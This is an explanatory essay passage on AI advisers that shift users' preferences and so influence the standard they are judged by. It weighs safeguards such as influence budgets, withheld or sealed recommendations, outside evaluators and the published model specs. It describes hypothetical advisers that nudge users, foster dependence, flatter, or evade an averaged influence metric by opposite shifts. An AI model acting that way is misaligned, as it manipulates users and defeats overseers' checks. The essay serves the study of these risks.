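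This difference does not always favour teachers and therapists over chatbots. If a school's pupils would have come to love whatever it taught them, their gratitude is no better evidence than Mira's 8. The school may still be excellent, but we would have to judge that by something else, such as whether the pupils can read and feel free to disagree with their teachers.

An adviser could therefore be right to recommend the town even to the Mira who rates it 3, if she says she is tired of caring only about standing and wants to learn to enjoy a quiet life. She would be asking for the change that the test of unambiguous desirability rules out. Her rating of 8 a year later still would not show that the advice had worked, since she would have given the promotion an 8 as well. But she could check whether she had learned to enjoy a quiet life. She might not have, for example if she still couldn't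 sit through a quiet evening without checking her email.

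## How could an AI adviser be kept from influencing the standard it is judged by?

Even if a developer cannot decide which of Mira's selves should judge the advice, they could still try to stop the adviser from determining which self she becomes. Most proposals for doing this are untested, and each makes the adviser less useful in some way.

### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on how far an AI system may shift people's preferences. They compare a person's preferences at each date with what they would have been under a baseline, such as having no adviser:

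*gap(t) = d(average preferences at time t with the adviser, average preferences at time t under the baseline)*

Here d is some measure of distance. The adviser must meet two conditions:

*gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B*

*gap(t) ≤ δ at every time t*

Suppose Tomas gives friendship 40% of the weight when he judges his life, and would continue to do so without an adviser. His developer checks once a month, and sets δ at 10 percentage points and B at 60. An adviser that lowers the weight by 5 points a month breaks the second condition in the third month, when the gap reaches 15. If it stops lowering the weight once the gap reaches 10, it breaks the first condition in the seventh month, when the monthly gaps add up to 65. A lasting change therefore uses up more of the budget than a temporary one of the same size.

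Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits how far they can be from the baseline at any one time. An adviser could still move Tomas by 10 points overnight. To limit speed, the developer would have to cap how much the distance from the baseline grows each month.

Because the formula compares averages, opposite changes can also cancel out. Suppose that, without advice, people like Mira would keep weighting standing and quiet equally. An adviser could teach a random half of them to care only about standing and the rest to care only about quiet. Everyone's preferences would have changed, but the gap would be zero. A developer could avoid this by comparing the whole spread of preferences rather than only the average.

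The baseline is harder to fix, because nobody can observe how Tomas would have turned out without an adviser. A developer could withhold the adviser from some people and compare them with people who have it. If the weights have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 people in each group would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. But the comparison would measure only the average shift among clients, not the shift in Tomas. And as chatbots spread, people without an adviser will increasingly hear a chatbot's advice from their friends.

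The result also depends on which baseline the developer picks. Without an adviser, Mira would have tossed a coin, so on average she would have ended up giving standing 25% of the weight, quiet 25% and company 50%. An adviser that always recommends the promotion changes these to 50%, 0% and 50%. The total difference is 50 points, even if the adviser said only one sentence. If the baseline were a human career counsellor who always recommends promotions, the total difference would be zero. Kanwal and Tran allow for such baselines and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor.

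They have not tested the budget on people or specified the baseline, the limits or the measure of distance. They also point out that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the odds are the same. An adviser that wrote its own questionnaire could therefore make its influence look smaller than it was.

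### Making no recommendation

An adviser could also influence people less by sometimes making no recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models people who treat an algorithm's recommendation as the default. They face an extra penalty if they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. A judge, for example, may hesitate to release a defendant against an algorithm's advice, because the judge will be in more trouble if that defendant commits a crime.

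Take a client who is considering a job that may turn out badly. Let *a* be the cost of turning down a good job, *b* the cost of accepting a bad one, and Δ the extra cost of having ignored a warning. After the adviser warns her against the job, she accepts it only if

*chance that the job is bad ≤ a / (a + b + Δ)*

The chance on the left already includes anything she learned from the warning. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and she does not mind having ignored advice, she will accept a risk of up to 50%. If Δ is also 1, she will accept only 33%, so the warning has changed how much risk she is willing to take as well as what she believes.

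One of their examples shows how silence can help. Suppose the job has two possible drawbacks, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The client can judge how bad the boss is, the adviser can judge how shaky the firm is, and the job is a mistake if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the client chooses wrongly this often:

| | No adviser | Adviser always recommends for or against | Adviser may also stay silent |
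|---|---|---|---|
| Client treats the recommendation only as evidence | 25% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Client follows every recommendation | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |

The adviser's silence helps both clients, but it helps the obedient one more because it makes her use what she knows about the boss. For the best results, the adviser should stay silent with her half the time, when the firm is neither clearly sound nor clearly shaky, but only a third of the time with the other client.

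McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none, as could happen if the client knew much more than the adviser but was afraid to overrule it. They also consider advisers that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Withholding a middling probability harms a client who would have used it well but can help one who would have followed it too closely.

The model is theoretical, though McLaughlin and Spiess cite research showing that recommendations change how judges weigh risks when they set bail. It also assumes that each job is either good or bad and that adviser and client agree on what counts as a mistake. Mira's choices have no right answer of this kind. An adviser that stays silent when it is least certain would say nothing about the promotion or the town, and so would not decide who she becomes. But the following year would still change her, and she would not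 have the help she wanted with her decision.

### Sealed forecasts

Adomavicius and colleagues found that predicted star ratings changed what people thought of songs and television, but a list of recommendations without ratings did not. This suggests that an adviser should hide its forecast from the client even when it makes a recommendation. It could send the forecast to someone else, who would open it only after the client had judged the outcome.

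Accurate forecasts raised Jonas's rating of the theatre from 3 to 7.5 and of the library from 5 to 6.25. An adviser that had to keep its forecasts hidden from Jonas would be accurate only if it predicted 3 for the theatre and 5 for the library, so it could no longer make the theatre look better by raising his expectations.

The forecast has to stay sealed until Jonas has given his rating, because false predictions in the sitcom experiment swayed even viewers who saw them after the episode. The recommendation can also reveal the forecast, since "Take the theatre job" implies that he will like it. To prevent this, an evaluator could randomly assign some willing clients to jobs and have the adviser seal a forecast for each client.

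Sealing a forecast deprives the client of any benefit from expecting it to come true. If Jonas would have auditioned for bigger parts because he expected to succeed, hiding the forecast would deny him a better year. He may also want to know the forecast before he chooses. A developer could limit these drawbacks by sealing forecasts for only a small sample of clients and using those forecasts to test the adviser.

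A sealed forecast wouldn't reveal what happened to Mira either. The adviser could write "8" and seal it before she chose, and the forecast would be right whichever life she went on to live. Sealing keeps her from being influenced by the forecast, but the life she lives would still change the standard she judges it by.

The person could instead state their own opinion before hearing the adviser's. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies, one of them on medical imaging, in which people followed an algorithm's recommendation less if they had already given a provisional judgement. An adviser could ask Mira which way she leans, and why, before it gives any advice. This would take her a few minutes, and she may still change her mind too readily once she hears the advice.

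### Letting someone else keep the score

A developer who both trains an adviser and judges its success has an incentive to ask questions that make the adviser look good. An outside evaluator could choose the questions and contact the clients instead. The UK AI Security Institute played this role when it tested GPT-4o.

But an independent evaluator does not help if it relies on the same approval, because Mira will say 8 to anyone who asks. The evaluator also needs to use evidence the adviser cannot change just by persuading her, such as her health, her savings and what she said she wanted beforehand.

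The developer must also avoid optimizing its adviser for the evaluator's scores. Suppose it releases five versions and keeps the one that scores highest. Even if it never trains on the scores, it has selected for whatever raises them, which could include changing people. The evaluator could prevent this by reserving some measures for a final test.

The developer would lose some of its best information about whether its advice works. If it trained the adviser on people's later reports, as Anderson and colleagues eventually want, those reports would no longer provide an independent check. Training only on immediate reactions would keep later approval out of the adviser's rewards, though it could encourage flattery. Clients would also lose some privacy, because a second organisation would have to learn about their jobs and marriages.

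### Trying it first

Kanwal and Tran also recommend that a system unsure of what someone wants should keep that person's options open, including their ability to want something else later. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly describes guidance that models should favour reversible actions when carrying out tasks for a user. For example, an adviser could suggest that Mira try each life for three months while her employer keeps her job open.

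A trial would teach her things that no description could, and she could go home if she hated it. But even a short trial can change her standard. Suppose that three months in a new life moves her weights a quarter of the way towards what they would be once she had settled there.

| | Weight on standing, quiet, company | Promotion | Small town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either trial | 50%, 50%, 0% | 6 | 6 |
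| After three months in the promotion | 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| After three more months in the town | 37.5%, 40.6%, 21.9% | 6.1 | 6.3 |

She ends up preferring the town, but if she had tried it first, she would have ended up preferring the promotion by the same margin. An adviser that chose the order could therefore still determine which life she prefers. Tossing a coin for the order would remove that power, but it would not help her find out which life is better. What she learned from each trial, such as whether the town's buses run on Sundays, would be a better guide than which one she likes at the end.

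Reversible steps can also add up, as they did when Ines switched from hiking to concerts, and some decisions can't be tried out first.

An adviser that recommends the promotion could also present the strongest case for the town. This would at least give Mira reasons to resist the recommendation, and people who had moved to the town could check whether they would make the same case. The advice would be longer and less decisive, which would annoy clients who just want an answer. Mira could also still grow fond of whichever life she chose.

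### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new one in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says that Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society.

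An adviser that followed these rules would not slip pictures of village greens into its recipes. But it could still tell Mira to take the promotion and give accurate reasons, and the year that followed would change the standard by which she judges the advice, as before.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to avoid fostering reliance on itself that is not in the person's interest. They accept reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

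That last example would have helped Tomas early on, when he still had friends to ring. A year later, he would reflect on his evenings with the adviser and endorse them, because he would judge them by what he wants by then. The standard would protect him better if it specified when he had to endorse his reliance. Askell and Carlsmith also hope people will come away from Claude "feeling better off", but Tomas feels better off even as he relies on the adviser.

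OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set the aim of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. In March 2026, OpenAI described a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that does not benefit them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how assistants should relate to teenagers. A larger revision on 29 October, summarised in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), organised the guidance around five values, including human agency and care.

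A promise to serve users' benefit rules out keeping Tomas talking merely to sell him a subscription. But it doesn't settle who decides whether his evenings benefit him, and if the company asks Tomas, he will say they do.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test OpenAI has published of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The example run in *model spec evals* covers 587 samples, and an AI model grades the replies. OpenAI says the results show real improvement from one model to the next, but that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

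Such a test can show whether a reply is one-sided or flattering. But OpenAI would have to follow users for months to find out whether a model changes what they want. The company also wrote both the standard and the test. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should explain how they make their models follow such documents and report how far they succeed.

Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and they promise to be open about the differences. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations, which provides a partial check on users' autonomy, but they did not follow users over time.

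### People who want to change

All these safeguards face the objection that an adviser barred from influencing people's preferences cannot help anyone who wants different ones. A smoker may want to lose her craving for cigarettes, and an adviser that protected the craving would hardly be respecting her. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention does not work when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence.

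One reply is that a change someone has asked for differs from one that nobody mentioned. A developer could build this distinction into the influence budget by using the path the client requested as the baseline. If Diana asks her trainer to make her keener on exercise, her growing enthusiasm would use none of the budget. If the trainer also taught her to look down on friends who don't exercise, that change would use some of it.

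Diana's and Bob's cases also differ in consent, although their scores are identical. Diana could ask for the change on a day when she has some energy, but Bob would never ask an AI to make him believe conspiracy theories.

This works only if the request is specific enough for someone else to check whether the adviser kept to it. Mira could ask to enjoy quiet evenings more, for example. If she asks only to be happier, an adviser could cite her request to justify almost anything, including the third life and the loss of her friends.

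The adviser might also have prompted the request. After it has shown her pictures of village greens for months, Mira could sincerely ask it to help her learn to love the countryside. A developer could ask her to confirm the request after two weeks without the adviser. This would screen out a passing enthusiasm, but a taste that took months to form may well last longer than two weeks.

It is also unclear whether an assistant should obey when someone withdraws consent, as Alice did when she told hers to order a burger after all. The assistant's own soothing words may have changed her mind, but refusing would hold her to a wish she may have had good reason to abandon. Making her wait a day would do little harm when she wants a burger, but it could be dangerous for someone trying to stop a treatment that was making them ill.

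People who would benefit most from a change, like the women near Mahabubnagar, may never ask for it. One answer is that an adviser may correct people's factual beliefs without being asked, and let their preferences follow. Kanwal and Tran separately require that a system not make the beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate, and they allow it to correct errors where the evidence is reliable. In earlier research, they found that students' preferences about education changed once the students learned that some of their beliefs about it were wrong.

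But the influence budget does not distinguish this kind of change from any other. If the women learn that they are malnourished and come to want better food, their preferences move away from the baseline just as they would under manipulation. The developer could exempt changes that result from accurate information, but it would then have to identify those changes.

Mira asked only where to live, and she never agreed to a change in what she cares about. Her adviser cannot recommend either life without setting off such a change, but it can warn her that whichever life she chooses, she will probably come to prefer it and care less about what the other one offered. The warning is itself a forecast and may help bring about the change it predicts. But it would give her a chance to say which change she would mind less, or to ask for help in keeping some of what she values now.
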